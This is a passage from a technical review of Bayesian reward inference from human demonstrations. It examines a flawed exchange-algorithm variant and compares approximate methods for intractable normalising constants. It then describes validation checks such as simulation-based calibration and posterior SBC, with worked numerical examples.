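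The exchange algorithm needs as much simulated data as real data. Murray and colleagues call the simulated draw a replacement data set, and for N observations they simulate N values. With K independent demonstrations, a robot should therefore simulate K trajectories for each proposed θ′. The algorithm that Hoegerman and Losey print for independent demonstrations simulates only one, ξ′, and counts it K times. Apart from the prior, its ratio is

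exp(β Σ [R(ξᵢ, θ′) − R(ξᵢ, θ)]) × exp(βK[R(ξ′, θ) − R(ξ′, θ′)])

The normalising functions still cancel, but the second factor is now a single noisy estimate of Z(θ)/Z(θ′) raised to the power K. By Jensen's inequality, the average of its Kth power is higher than the Kth power of its average. The balance argument also fails, because a person who makes K independent choices does not produce K copies of one trajectory.

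A problem with two possible outcomes, x and y, can show the effect. Under hypothesis A, exp(β × reward) is 4 for x and 1 for y. Under B, it is 1 for both. The hypotheses have equal prior probability, and the person chooses x twice. Since Z is 5 under A and 2 under B, the likelihoods are (4/5)² = 0.64 and (1/2)² = 0.25. The exact belief in A is 0.64/0.89, or 71.9%.

Now let the walk stand at A and propose B. The two real x's contribute a factor of (1/4)² = 1/16. Each simulated x contributes a factor of 4, and each simulated y a factor of 1. Under B, x and y are equally likely:

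| Simulation under B | Probability | Chance of moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Two draws: x and x | 1/4 | 1 |
| Two draws: one x, one y | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two draws: y and y | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| One reused draw: x | 1/2 | 1 |
| One reused draw: y | 1/2 | 1/16 |

With two independent draws, the average chance of moving from A to B is 39.1%. Moves from B to A always succeed, so the walk spends 1/(1 + 0.391) = 71.9% of its time at A, which is the exact answer. With one reused draw, the average chance of moving from A to B is 53.1%. Moves from B to A still always succeed, so the belief in A falls to 65.3%.

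More demonstrations make the error worse:

| Data | Exact belief in A | With one reused draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 x | 71.9% | 65.3% |
| 3 x | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| 8 x and 2 y | 87.3% | 33.3% |
| Unlimited data from a person who follows A (80% x) | 100% | 28.6% |
| Unlimited data from a person who follows B (50% x) | 0% | 28.6% |

The data in the third row are exactly what a person who follows A produces on average, yet the algorithm gives B the higher probability. When K is large, the ratio is either enormous or close to zero, depending on whether the one simulated outcome is x or y. The walk then moves from A to B whenever a simulated B-person picks x (half the time), and from B to A whenever a simulated A-person picks y (a fifth of the time). In the limit, these rates give A a share of 0.2/0.7, whatever mixture of x and y the real person chose.

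The cup problem is less extreme. At β = 1, unlimited demonstrations from a person who wants the cup horizontal would give an 86% belief in "horizontal", whereas exact inference would give 100%.

The error shrinks when θ′ is close to θ, because R(ξ′, θ) and R(ξ′, θ′) are then nearly equal and even the Kth power of their ratio stays close to one. Hoegerman and Losey's algorithm proposes nearby values. But as K grows, the steps have to shrink in proportion to 1/K, while the posterior's width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. Crossing the posterior then takes about K times as many steps, so small steps save little computation compared with simulating K trajectories.

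Using three demonstrations and small steps may have kept the error low in the simulated tasks. If the experiments followed the printed rule, the good results came from a flawed version of the method, and a corrected one would probably do better. The study with real users is more reliable here, because the dependent version treats all the corrections as a single observation with a single normaliser, so one simulated sequence of corrections is the right number.

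Hoegerman's master's thesis, *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), prints the algorithm again, still with one simulated trajectory. It also divides one reward by another where the paper subtracts them, which contradicts the thesis's own formula for the acceptance probability. The pseudocode is therefore not a reliable guide to what the program does. Hoegerman and Losey released their code, so this can be checked at the call to the inner sampler. For K independent demonstrations, the program should simulate K separate trajectories for each proposed θ′ and add up their reward differences, instead of multiplying one difference by K.

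### Choosing a method

Haran and colleagues compared several current algorithms on the image, marriage and questionnaire models. They recommend double MH as effective, widely applicable and easier to program than most alternatives, provided the user checks the quality of the samples. They caution that this advice is based on a few examples. Perfect sampling was not viable in any of these examples, which ruled out the exchange algorithm.

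Two of the alternatives may suit reward learning when θ has only a few weights. The first, from *Bayesian computation for intractable normalizing constants* (Atchadé, Lartillot and Robert, 2008), updates its estimate of the normalising function at every step, using the whole history of the walk. It is exact in the long run, but needs a set of reference values of θ that covers the plausible region. For the marriage model, which has two parameters, it needed at least 200 reference values.

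The other builds a surrogate by estimating the normalising function at selected values of θ in advance and fitting a smooth curve through the results. An ordinary random walk then uses the curve. On the image model, which has a single parameter, 20 values were enough, and this was the fastest of the methods that passed the quality check, at 2.4 minutes. Robot tasks with two to four features are small enough to make this worth trying, especially when each simulation requires planning, because the simulations can run in parallel before the inference starts. The bias in log Ẑ carries over into the fitted curve and so into the posterior.

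| Method | What it requires | Exact in the long run? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange algorithm | An exact simulation of the person for every proposed θ′ | Yes | Exact simulation is rarely possible |
| Double MH | An inner random walk over trajectories | Only if the inner walk also grows without limit | Choosing the length of the inner walk |
| Russian roulette | Repeated unbiased estimates of Z(θ) | Yes | High variance, and so many simulations |
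| Adaptive estimation of Z(θ) | Reference values covering the plausible θ | Yes | Placing those values |
| Surrogate for Z(θ) | Simulations across the range of θ in advance | No | Covering the range when θ has many weights |

Haran and colleagues also tried variational inference, which fits a bell curve to the posterior. It failed the quality check on the marriage model by a wide margin, even after careful tuning, because it misrepresented the relationship between the two parameters. They judged double MH the practical choice for the 78-parameter questionnaire model, but their best assurance of its accuracy was the rule of thumb for the inner chain.

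These methods are unnecessary when the machine models one action at a time and there are only a few possible actions, because simulating an action requires the same Q-values as computing the normalising sum exactly. Simulation becomes useful when the actions are continuous, as with the torques on a robot's joints.

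## Testing the computation on simulated people

Nobody knows a real person's θ, but a researcher can invent a person, choose their θ and simulate what they would do. The researcher can then test the computation without real data or an exact posterior to compare against. The quickest check takes seconds, and the most thorough repeats the whole inference hundreds of times.

### Adding a constant

Giving every trajectory the same extra reward does not change what a person does, so it should not change the posterior either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for features. Shifting every trajectory's features by a fixed vector φ₀ multiplies the numerator of the likelihood and every term of Z(θ) by exp(β θ · φ₀). This factor cancels, but it remains in the likelihood if the computation omits Z(θ).

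To run the check, a researcher computes the log-odds between a few pairs of reward functions, adds the constant and computes them again. The two results should agree to within rounding error. Comparing two sets of MCMC samples would also work, but would add sampling noise. In the cup problem, deleting the "+1" adds 5 to the reward of every angle under "horizontal". For a level cup at β = 1, the exact belief in "horizontal" stays at 95%, but the belief computed by code that drops Z(θ) jumps from 3% to 83%.

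For this check to work, the constant has to differ between reward functions, because a 5 added under both hypotheses cancels from the odds even if the code omits Z(θ). The constant also has to be added once per trajectory, not once per step, unless all trajectories have the same length. On the path to the café, an extra point per step would be a reason to keep walking, so correct code should give a different posterior.

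The max approximation and averaging over a fixed sample of alternatives both pass, because the constant cancels in each. The flawed exchange algorithm that reuses one simulated trajectory K times also passes, because the constant enters its ratio K times with each sign and so cancels. This check is therefore good for detecting a missing normaliser, but a pass is little evidence that the normaliser is accurate.

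### Checking that the probabilities add up to one

The probabilities of everything a person could do must add up to one. For a choice between two options, a researcher can simply add the two numbers, and the comparison rule of Palan and colleagues fails at once. For trajectories the sum is the integral that nobody can compute, but simulation gives a way to check it. The researcher simulates demonstrations from a person with reward function θ′ and averages the ratio of two likelihoods:

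average of P(ξ | θ) / P(ξ | θ′) over ξ drawn from P(ξ | θ′) = ∫ P(ξ | θ) dξ = 1

The density P(ξ | θ′) appears once as the sampling distribution and once in the denominator, so it cancels. No inference is necessary.

For people simulated from "vertical" at β = 1, the average likelihood ratio of "horizontal" to "vertical" is 0.0017 when the code drops Z(θ) and 0.25 when it uses the maximum. The logarithms of these ratios, −6.38 and −1.38, equal the errors in log-odds per demonstration that the closed formulas gave earlier. The check therefore measures the size and direction of the bias without requiring the value of Z(θ).

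That reading holds only if the normaliser is wrong by a fixed factor. If the code instead averages over ten random angles, drawn afresh for each hypothesis and each demonstration, the check gives 1.59. This is above one, as it should be, because sampling favours the narrow objective. But log 1.59 is 0.46, well above the average log-odds error of 0.17, because occasional very low estimates of Z(θ) strongly affect the average ratio.

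The estimate is more precise when the simulated people have the broader objective, which covers the angles that both hypotheses favour. In the example above, the ratio computed with the exact likelihood has a standard deviation of 2.8, so 1,000 simulated demonstrations estimate its average to within about 0.09. If the simulated people instead have the "horizontal" objective and the ratio is inverted, the standard deviation is 10.8, and the same precision takes 15 times as many demonstrations.

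For a trajectory described by 70 numbers, the ratio between two very different reward functions would be far too noisy to average. Neighbouring values of θ work better. The discrepancy is smaller for neighbours, but the noise shrinks in proportion, so the test loses little sensitivity.

This check only works on code that returns a likelihood, so it can't be used on the exchange algorithm or double MH. It also doesn't test any step after the likelihood, including the random walk and any bell curve fitted to the posterior.

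### Averaging the posterior over many people

Testing the rest of the calculation means running it. An obvious approach is to invent one person, simulate their behaviour and see whether the posterior finds the right θ. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, show why this can mislead. In their example, the unknown has a standard bell-curve prior, its true value is 0, and one noisy measurement happens to give 2.1. The correct posterior has its centre at 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. Faulty code that sets both variances ten times too high has the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.24, and the truth is only half a standard deviation away. The wrong code looks better. (Talts and colleagues print the widths as 0.5 and 5, which are the variances.)

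In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) add that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single value of θ. Testing the code on one simulated person can still reveal a blatant error, but it cannot show that the code is right.

The remedy is to draw many people from the prior, simulate each one's behaviour and run the inference on that behaviour. If the inference is exact, the average of the resulting posteriors must equal the prior. A predictable average shift would mean the prior was wrong, but here it is correct by construction because the simulated people were drawn from it.

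For one demonstration per person in the cup problem at β = 1, the average beliefs in "horizontal" are as follows:

| Calculation | People who want "horizontal" | People who want "vertical" | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 81% | 19% | 50% |
| Z(θ) set to 1 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Z_max | 60% | 10% | 35% |

The max approximation's answers look sensible for both groups, and only the overall average shows the error. With 100 simulated people, the shortfall of 15 percentage points is 4.6 standard errors. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) runs this check as a t-test. For each simulation, it compares the computed probability of a hypothesis with 1 if that hypothesis generated the data, or with 0 if it did not.

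Each simulated person should give as many demonstrations as the real people did, because some errors appear only when K is large. In the two-outcome problem from the exchange algorithm, reusing a single simulated draw is correct with one demonstration per person, and the average belief in hypothesis A is 50%. With two demonstrations the average is 48%, a difference that would take thousands of simulated people to detect reliably, and with ten it is 34%.

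Checking the average probabilities misses errors that treat the hypotheses symmetrically. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and a demonstration points to the right one 70% of the time. If the machine always gives the indicated hypothesis a probability of 90%, it is badly overconfident, yet the average probability it gives each hypothesis is still 50%.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses the same simulated people but also tests the width of the posterior. Talts and colleagues developed it from a method by Cook, Gelman and Rubin. For a single weight θ, it works like this:

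1. Draw a true value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from a person with that value.
3. Run the inference on those demonstrations and draw L samples from the computed posterior.
4. Record the rank of θ̃, which is the number of posterior samples below it, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat for N simulated people and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computation is correct, each rank has probability 1/(L + 1), whatever the shape of the posterior. Among simulated people who produced the same demonstrations, the true values are distributed according to the exact posterior for those demonstrations, by definition. The L samples come from the same distribution. So θ̃ and the samples are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and θ̃ is equally likely to have any rank among them.

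The shape of the histogram often shows what has gone wrong:

| Histogram | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| More high ranks than low ones | The posterior is too low on average |
| More low ranks than high ones | The posterior is too high on average |
| Too many ranks at both ends | The posterior is too narrow |
| Too many ranks in the middle | The posterior is too wide |
| Spikes at the lowest and highest ranks | The MCMC samples are too similar to one another |

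The spikes can appear even when the random walk is correct, because successive steps are close together. Talts and colleagues thin the walk, keeping only every tenth or hundredth step, until the remaining samples are nearly independent. SBC detects the error in the overconfident example with 70% and 90%, which the average posterior does not show, because the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each contain 19% of the people instead of 10%.

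Bajgar and colleagues' coverage test of AVRIL is a simpler version of the same idea. SBC would have shown AVRIL's overconfidence as too many ranks at the ends of the histogram. The histogram checks intervals of every width at once and distinguishes intervals that are too narrow from intervals in the wrong place.

With only two hypotheses, many posterior samples equal θ̃ exactly. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) breaks these ties by choosing a rank at random among the tied positions. If "horizontal" counts as 1 and "vertical" as 0 in the cup problem, the max approximation puts 6% of people in the lowest tenth of ranks and 15% in the highest. Leaving out Z(θ) puts 5% in the lowest and 55% in the highest. Both histograms rise to the right, which correctly indicates that the computed beliefs in "horizontal" are too low.

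A histogram shows the direction of an error better than its size. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, also measure how many posterior standard deviations each true value lies above or below its posterior mean. Over many simulations, these differences should have a standard deviation of 1. When they deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, their standard deviation was 3.08.

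### How many simulated people, and at what cost

Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulated people for each bar of the histogram, so a histogram with ten bars needs about 200 people. *The Three Hundred Project* (2026), an astronomy paper, also used 200 data sets when it tested a method for measuring the expansion rate of the universe with SBC.

A test with 200 simulated people would easily reveal a missing normaliser in the cup problem, since the top bar would contain about 110 people instead of 20. The max approximation is harder to spot, because its top bar would typically contain 30 people, which is within the range Talts and colleagues shade as ordinary variation. The trend across all ten bars is clearer. The average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.575 instead of 0.5, a difference of nearly four standard errors. With 1,000 people, the top bar alone would be well outside the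 shaded range.

To detect small errors, Talts and colleagues also plot the cumulative distribution of the ranks. They did this for a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, fitted with a refined form of the Laplace approximation. With 1,000 simulated data sets, no bar of the histogram looked unusual, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. They attribute the error to surveys with very few positive cases, which contain little information. Reward models are similarly prone to error for people who always choose the same way.

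The total computing time depends mainly on how long one inference takes. Modrák and colleagues say that checking whether a random walk has converged usually takes the equivalent of at least 100 independent samples, so 200 simulated people require about 20,000. At the speeds measured on the gridworld with 144 squares, ValueWalk would take a little over four hours to produce these samples, and the original PolicyWalk would take 57 days. The simulated people are independent of one another, so 200 processors would reduce the 57 days to about seven hours.

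Even so, many researchers lack the computing time for this test. In *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) considered a related score, the average log-probability that an algorithm gives to the true parameters. They judged that reliable results would take hundreds of inferences, which is feasible only when each one is fast. Testing on a few simulated people is still worthwhile because it can catch gross errors.

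Some studies have already done most of the computing this test needs. Hoegerman and Losey, for example, ran every method on 100 simulated people per robot task. If the people's θ came from the robot's prior, ranking each θ among its posterior samples would have taken almost no extra computing and would have tested the widths of the posteriors as well as their means.

Researchers often choose a prior wider than their actual beliefs, to be safe, and SBC then simulates people unlike anyone real. Gelman and colleagues mention an air pollution study whose prior generated air denser than a black hole. In the earlier example, where the reward weight has a prior standard deviation of 5, about a third of the simulated people have a weight beyond ±5 and choose the same way more than 99% of the time. A Laplace approximation could fail SBC because of these people and still work well for real users, whose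 preferences are weaker. Gelman and colleagues suggest drawing the simulated people from a narrower range around values estimated from the real data.

### A method that learns nothing can pass

A program that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior passes the rank test. The true values and the "posterior" samples both come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform. The program also passes the average-posterior check, because the average of many copies of the prior is the prior.

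Value inference fails this way when double MH takes no inner steps. If the inner walk is somewhat too short, the posterior is too wide and the SBC histogram has a hump in the middle. As the walk gets shorter still, the posterior approaches the prior and the histogram eventually becomes flat again, so double MH with no inner steps passes SBC even though it is less accurate than a version that fails.

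A program that ignores only part of the data can also pass SBC. In the earlier example, where a person guides an arm past an obstacle, the inner walk never crosses to the other side. If the routes on the two sides are mirror images, the program computes the correct posterior for someone who saw the route but not which side it was on. Modrák and colleagues prove that such a posterior passes every version of SBC that ranks only functions of θ.

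Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, recommend also measuring sharpness, meaning how narrow the intervals are at a given level of confidence. Measuring sharpness takes no extra inference. If the posterior is nearly as wide as the prior for most simulated people, either the demonstrations contain little information or the program isn't using the information in them.

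Modrák and colleagues give a more direct remedy, which is to rank a test quantity f(θ, data) instead of θ̃ itself. This quantity may depend on the demonstrations as well as on θ. The argument for uniform ranks still holds because it applies to any function of θ once the data are fixed. They prove that if a computed posterior is wrong in any way, some test quantity will reveal it. The ratio of the exact posterior density to the computed one always works, but calculating it requires the exact posterior density, which would make the test unnecessary. As a practical default, they recommend ranking the likelihood of all the data alongside the individual parameters.

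They tried this on a problem with two unknown means and deliberately wrong posteriors:

- When the posterior equalled the prior, the parameters passed, but the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations.
- When the posterior ignored one of three observations, the likelihood needed about 20 simulations to detect it reliably.
- When it ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly.
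- When each parameter had the right distribution but the correlation between them was missing, both parameters passed. The likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem, and the sum and difference of the parameters also failed.

The last result matters for reward models that treat their weights as independent. If politeness and length usually occur together in the training data, the difference between their weights should be one of the test quantities, because the mean-field approximation is most overconfident about that difference. With thousands of weights, testing each one separately would produce many false alarms. *Posterior SBC* (2025) points out that a single test on the log-likelihood removes the need to correct for this.

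### When the likelihood is out of reach

The exact likelihood of demonstrations contains Z(θ), which the machine can't compute. But the test quantity doesn't have to be the exact likelihood, because a correct posterior gives uniform ranks for any function of θ and the data. We can therefore rank an approximate likelihood, even one that would bias the inference.

The choice of quantity does affect what the test can detect. In the cup problem, ranking by raw reward only repeats the test on θ, because "vertical" gives every angle a higher reward than "horizontal" does, so the hypotheses are in the same order for every demonstration. The likelihood with Z_max in place of Z(θ) ranks "horizontal" higher for angles below 15 degrees and "vertical" higher for angles above. If a program returns the prior, 83% of the ranks for this quantity are in the upper half, instead of the 50% expected from a correct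 program, so 20 simulated people are usually enough to detect the error. The exact likelihood would do only slightly better, at 87%.

The log-likelihood is slow to reveal some errors. Modrák and colleagues describe a case from a user forum in which the exponent in a change-of-variables formula was too small by one. The error left out a factor that depended on the parameters, much like a missing Z(θ), and biased the results only slightly. One of the parameters and the log of the prior density revealed it fastest, while the log-likelihood was slow. Adding more test quantities helps with such cases, but each one increases the risk of a false alarm.

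### What the simulator has to get right

All these checks except the constant check and the direct sum of probabilities need draws from the Boltzmann model, which are hard to get for long trajectories. They are easier to get here than inside the exchange algorithm, because SBC needs only one data set per simulated person, so a researcher can run a much longer random walk for each.

The simulator must not have the same weaknesses as the inference. If the same kind of short walk generates the simulated people and runs inside double MH, it may never cross the obstacle in either place, and the two results can match even though both are wrong. Starting the simulator's walk from several very different trajectories reduces this risk.

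The simulated people should also plan as the intended model says they do, even when the inference uses a shortcut. Suppose the intended model is a person who plans all the way to the café, but the inference uses the two-step planner to save time. The shortcut passes the test if the simulated people also look only two steps ahead, because the average probability assigned to "café" is then exactly 50%, but it fails if they plan fully, because the average is then 21%. Using the full planner in the simulator is often practical even though it is slower, since the simulator has to plan only once for each simulated person, while the inference has to plan for every reward function it tries.

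When an SBC test fails, the error could be in the simulator, the code for the model or the inference algorithm, as Modrák and colleagues note. The checks that need less computation help to locate the error. If the likelihood ratios average to one but SBC fails, the likelihood is probably right, and the random walk or the summary of the posterior is the first place to look.

### A correct computation can still misread the person

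If the code passes every check, a researcher can conclude at most that it computes the posterior for the assumed model. Talts and colleagues state that SBC tests only the computation. The simulated people follow the Boltzmann formula because the researcher programmed them to, so the results don't show whether real people do.

For example, exact inference that assumes β = 5 in the cup problem passes SBC, because the simulated people also have β = 5. It still learns the wrong objective from a real person who wants the cup level but behaves like β = 0.5. Inference also fails for the person who can't turn their wrist beyond 25 degrees, and SBC doesn't detect this because all the simulated people can reach every angle.

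Gelman and colleagues suggest simulating data from one model and fitting a different one to see how bad the inferences become. A researcher could simulate people with β = 0.5, with stiff wrists or with short planning horizons, and run the unchanged inference on each group. This shows which assumptions would harm the inferences most if they were wrong, but finding out which are wrong requires data from real people.

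## Testing and correcting the posterior for the data in hand

Simulation-based calibration averages over many simulated people, but a researcher usually has to trust one posterior, computed from one person's demonstrations. *Posterior SBC* describes two ways in which the average can mislead. If a method's answers are too high for some values of θ and too low for others, the errors cancel. If the method fails only in a small region, its successes elsewhere hide the failures. Either way, the real person may be in a region where the method fails. Several tests therefore use the real demonstrations, and the simplest only require running the same program again.

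### Doubling the computing budget

A machine that averages N random alternatives underestimates log Z(θ) by about v/(2N), where v is the relative variance. The average result is then log Z − c/N with N samples and log Z − c/(2N) with 2N, where c = v/2. The following combination removes c:

2 × (result at 2N) − (result at N)

Numerical analysts call this Richardson extrapolation. For "horizontal" in the cup problem at β = 1, the exact log Z is −6.61. The average estimate is −6.79 with ten sampled angles and −6.69 with 20, so a researcher would see the result drift upwards by 0.10. The formula gives −6.59. In the table, each extrapolated figure combines its own row with the row above:

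| Sampled angles | β = 1: average error in log Z | Extrapolated | β = 5: average error in log Z | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.18 | – | −2.01 | – |
| 20 | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.83 | +0.35 |
| 40 | −0.04 | +0.004 | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| 80 | −0.02 | +0.001 | −0.14 | +0.05 |

Extrapolation works less well at β = 5, because the samples are still too small for the 1/N rule. This is visible in the drift, which should halve with each doubling under the rule but shrinks faster at β = 5, from 1.18 to 0.50 to 0.19.

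*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* expresses the same bias using the sample efficiency ε = 1/(1 + v), which can serve as another warning. The effective number of samples is Nε. At β = 5, ε is 5%, so ten angles count as about half a sample. However, a machine that estimates ε from the same ten angles will never get an effective number below one, so a reassuring estimate from a small sample means little.

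The plain estimate of log Z is guaranteed to be too low on average, but extrapolation removes that guarantee. The extrapolated estimate can be too high, as it is throughout the table. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) makes this point about Nowozin's jackknife. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) notes that repeating the jackknife removes bias terms in higher powers of 1/N.

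Random error can be much larger than the drift in a single comparison. If a researcher compares ten angles with 20 new ones at β = 1, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7, against an expected drift of 0.10. Goda and Ishikawa (2019), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of log marginal likelihood*, instead split one sample into two halves. They average the logarithms from the two halves and subtract the result from the logarithm for the full sample. Most of the random error cancels, and in the cup problem the standard deviation falls to a little over 0.1. A machine that draws 20 fresh angles for each of 20 demonstrations gets 20 such comparisons without extra simulation, and their average is precise enough to be useful.

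Goda and Ishikawa also turn this comparison into an unbiased estimate of log Z, which equals the average small-sample estimate plus the average correction from each doubling of the sample size. They pick one term of this infinite series at random and divide it by the probability of picking it. The variance and expected computing time both stay finite if large samples are rare enough, but not too rare.

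Doubling is a useful test for other budgets too, such as the inner steps of double MH or the sweeps of a planner. The extrapolation formula doesn't carry over, because those errors generally don't fall as 1/N. A stable result is also weaker evidence for these budgets, because an inner walk that can't get past an obstacle will still be stuck at twice the length. Doubling can't detect the error from leaving out Z(θ) or replacing it with its maximum, because neither shortcut involves a sample size.

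### Changing the order of the data

Exact inference gives the same posterior for independent demonstrations in any order or batches, but a program that fits a bell curve after each batch may not. Take the person with one reward weight θ and a prior standard deviation of 5, and suppose that they choose the option with more of the feature in four comparisons and the option with less in one. Fitting a new Laplace approximation after every comparison gives very different answers, depending on when the odd choice comes:

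| Calculation | Mean of θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| One Laplace fit to all five choices | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| One at a time, odd choice first | 1.78 | 1.12 |
| One at a time, odd choice last | 0.67 | 1.44 |

A researcher without the exact posterior would still see that the last two means differ by 1.11, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.55 or more. The same test would suit the Alignment Auditor's five sequential rounds.

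Getting the same posterior when the demonstrations are processed in different orders is weak evidence that the posterior is correct. The single Laplace fit doesn't depend on the order, yet its mean is 0.36 too low. Code that sets Z(θ) to 1 or uses the maximum also passes this test, because it multiplies one factor per demonstration and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

The test does not apply to demonstrations that depend on one another. In Hoegerman and Losey's model of sequential corrections, the reward penalizes the distance between each corrected trajectory and the one before it. Shuffling the corrections changes those distances, so even exact inference would give a different posterior.

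### Comparing shortcuts with opposite errors

The max approximation favours broad objectives, and averaging over random alternatives favours narrow ones. For a level cup at β = 1, the exact log-odds of "horizontal" are 2.95. The max approximation gives 1.57, and averaging over ten sampled angles gives 3.12 on average. At β = 5, the exact value is 9.46, and the two shortcuts give 7.85 and 11.3.

If both shortcuts lead to the same decision, the normaliser probably doesn't matter much for it, but if they disagree, it does. For instance, when a person wants the cup level but behaves like β = 0.5, each demonstration supplies average evidence of −0.32 under the max approximation and +0.75 with ten sampled angles. After 40 demonstrations, the two shortcuts would assign almost all the probability to opposite conclusions.

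This is a heuristic with no theorem behind it, and the exact answer can lie outside the interval. The max approximation's error comes from omitting every trajectory's contribution to Z(θ) except the best one's, whereas the sampling error depends on how unequal the contributions are. Suppose that under objective A, half of all trajectories are perfect and the rest each contribute a tenth as much. Under objective B, one trajectory is perfect and the others each contribute a quarter as much. The max approximation then favours A by 0.79 units per demonstration, and averaging over ten samples also favours it, by about 0.04.

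The comparison can fail in other ways:

- The direction of the sampling error holds only on average, so a single run may fall on the same side as the maximum.
- Adding each candidate's own best trajectory to the sample, as in inverse reward design, can reverse the sampling error, and then both shortcuts favour broad objectives.
- Both shortcuts may search the same wrong set of options. For the person who can't turn their wrist beyond 25 degrees, they would both approximate the wrong posterior.

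### Posterior SBC

*Posterior SBC* adapts simulation-based calibration to one data set by using the posterior from the real data as the new prior:

1. Run the inference on the real data and draw a value θ′ from the computed posterior.
2. Simulate new demonstrations from a person with reward function θ′.
3. Run the inference again on the real and simulated data together.
4. Record the rank of θ′ among the samples from this second posterior.
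5. Repeat with many values of θ′ and check that the ranks are uniform.

The argument is the same as for ordinary SBC. Given the real data, θ′ and the simulated demonstrations are a draw from their joint distribution, so θ′ is also a draw from the posterior given both sets of data. The researcher doesn't need to know the true posterior, because an error in either computation generally breaks this relationship.

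The max approximation fails this test in the cup problem. After one level cup at β = 1, the approximation gives "horizontal" a probability of 83%. The researcher therefore simulates people, 83% of whom want "horizontal", adds one demonstration from each and updates the belief. The average belief should stay at 83%, but it falls to 72%. The fall correctly indicates that the approximation gives "horizontal" too little probability. With exact inference, the belief would start at 95% and its average would stay there.

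One of the paper's case studies uses 50 groups with five measurements each. The unknowns include the overall mean, the spread between groups and the spread within them. The same structure would arise if a machine inferred how 50 people value something from five demonstrations each. Programmers can write this model in two ways that define the same posterior for the overall mean and the two spreads, but MCMC may explore one version much more easily than the other. The centred version describes each group by its own mean, and the non-centred version by its distance from the overall mean, measured in units of the spread between groups.

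Ordinary SBC with 500 simulated data sets found no problem with either version. The paper then ran 500 rounds of posterior SBC on each of two data sets:

| Data set | Centred version | Non-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ widely, measurements are precise | Passes | Fails for the overall mean and the spread between groups |
| Groups are nearly alike, measurements are noisy | Overestimates the spread between groups | Passes, with a hint of the same overestimate |

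Neither version is best for all data, so a researcher can't choose between them in advance. In this example, the standard MCMC diagnostics also raised warnings, but they did not show which quantity was wrong or in which direction.

Ordinary SBC can also find a problem that does not affect the real data, as it did for a model of lynx and hare populations. The problem came from unrealistic parameter values that the prior allowed. Posterior SBC avoided those values and completed 500 rounds in 2.5 hours, whereas 250 rounds of ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours.

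*Posterior SBC* describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the result. An error that enters each inference once, such as a wrongly coded prior, goes undetected because the two posteriors remain consistent with each other. Ordinary SBC can catch that error if the simulator draws people from the intended prior. If the researcher simulates as many demonstrations as the person gave, the second inference has twice as much data as the first. To keep the test closer to the real problem, the paper suggests using only part of the real data in the first inference.

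### Checking slopes and curvatures

Kang, Hughes and Haran (2021), in *Measuring Sample Quality in Algorithms for Intractable Normalizing Function Problems*, developed two diagnostics that compare the samples with the exact posterior without knowing its normalising constant. The curvature diagnostic is based on a fact about smooth densities, which statisticians know as the second Bartlett identity. Write π(θ) for the posterior density and u(θ) for the slope of log π(θ). With one weight,

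u(θ)² + u′(θ) = π″(θ)/π(θ)

Averaging the right-hand side over the posterior gives the integral of π″(θ), which is zero if the density flattens out at both ends. The average squared slope then equals the average curvature, −u′(θ).

In the earlier example with five unanimous comparisons, the average squared slope and average curvature of the log-posterior are both 0.21 under the exact posterior. With samples from the Laplace approximation, they are 1.28 and 0.36. They differ because the approximation puts too many samples at negative weights, where the true log-posterior is steep. A researcher can detect this error by computing and comparing the two averages, without knowing any of the exact results.

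With p weights, the identity gives p(p + 1)/2 equations, one for each distinct entry of a matrix. Kang and colleagues combine the mismatches into one number, which would follow a chi-squared distribution if the samples came from the right posterior. They treat values above the 99th percentile as a sign of poor samples. The threshold is 6.63 for one weight and 11.34 for two.

Demonstrations make this harder because u(θ) contains the slope of log Z(θ). Kang and colleagues estimate that slope by simulation. For a reward θ · Φ(ξ), it depends on the average features that a person with weights θ would produce, and simulated trajectories supply that average. With K independent demonstrations, the same trajectories also give the curvature:

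curvature = −∇² log P(θ) + K β² × (covariance of Φ over simulated trajectories)

The simulation must be much larger than the data set. With N independent simulated trajectories, noise in the estimated slope raises the slope's average square by about K/N times the likelihood's share of the curvature. Kang and colleagues used 200,000 simulations for every distinct posterior sample. On a 20-core machine, the curvature diagnostic took about five hours for a one-parameter model and 60 hours for a two-parameter social network model.

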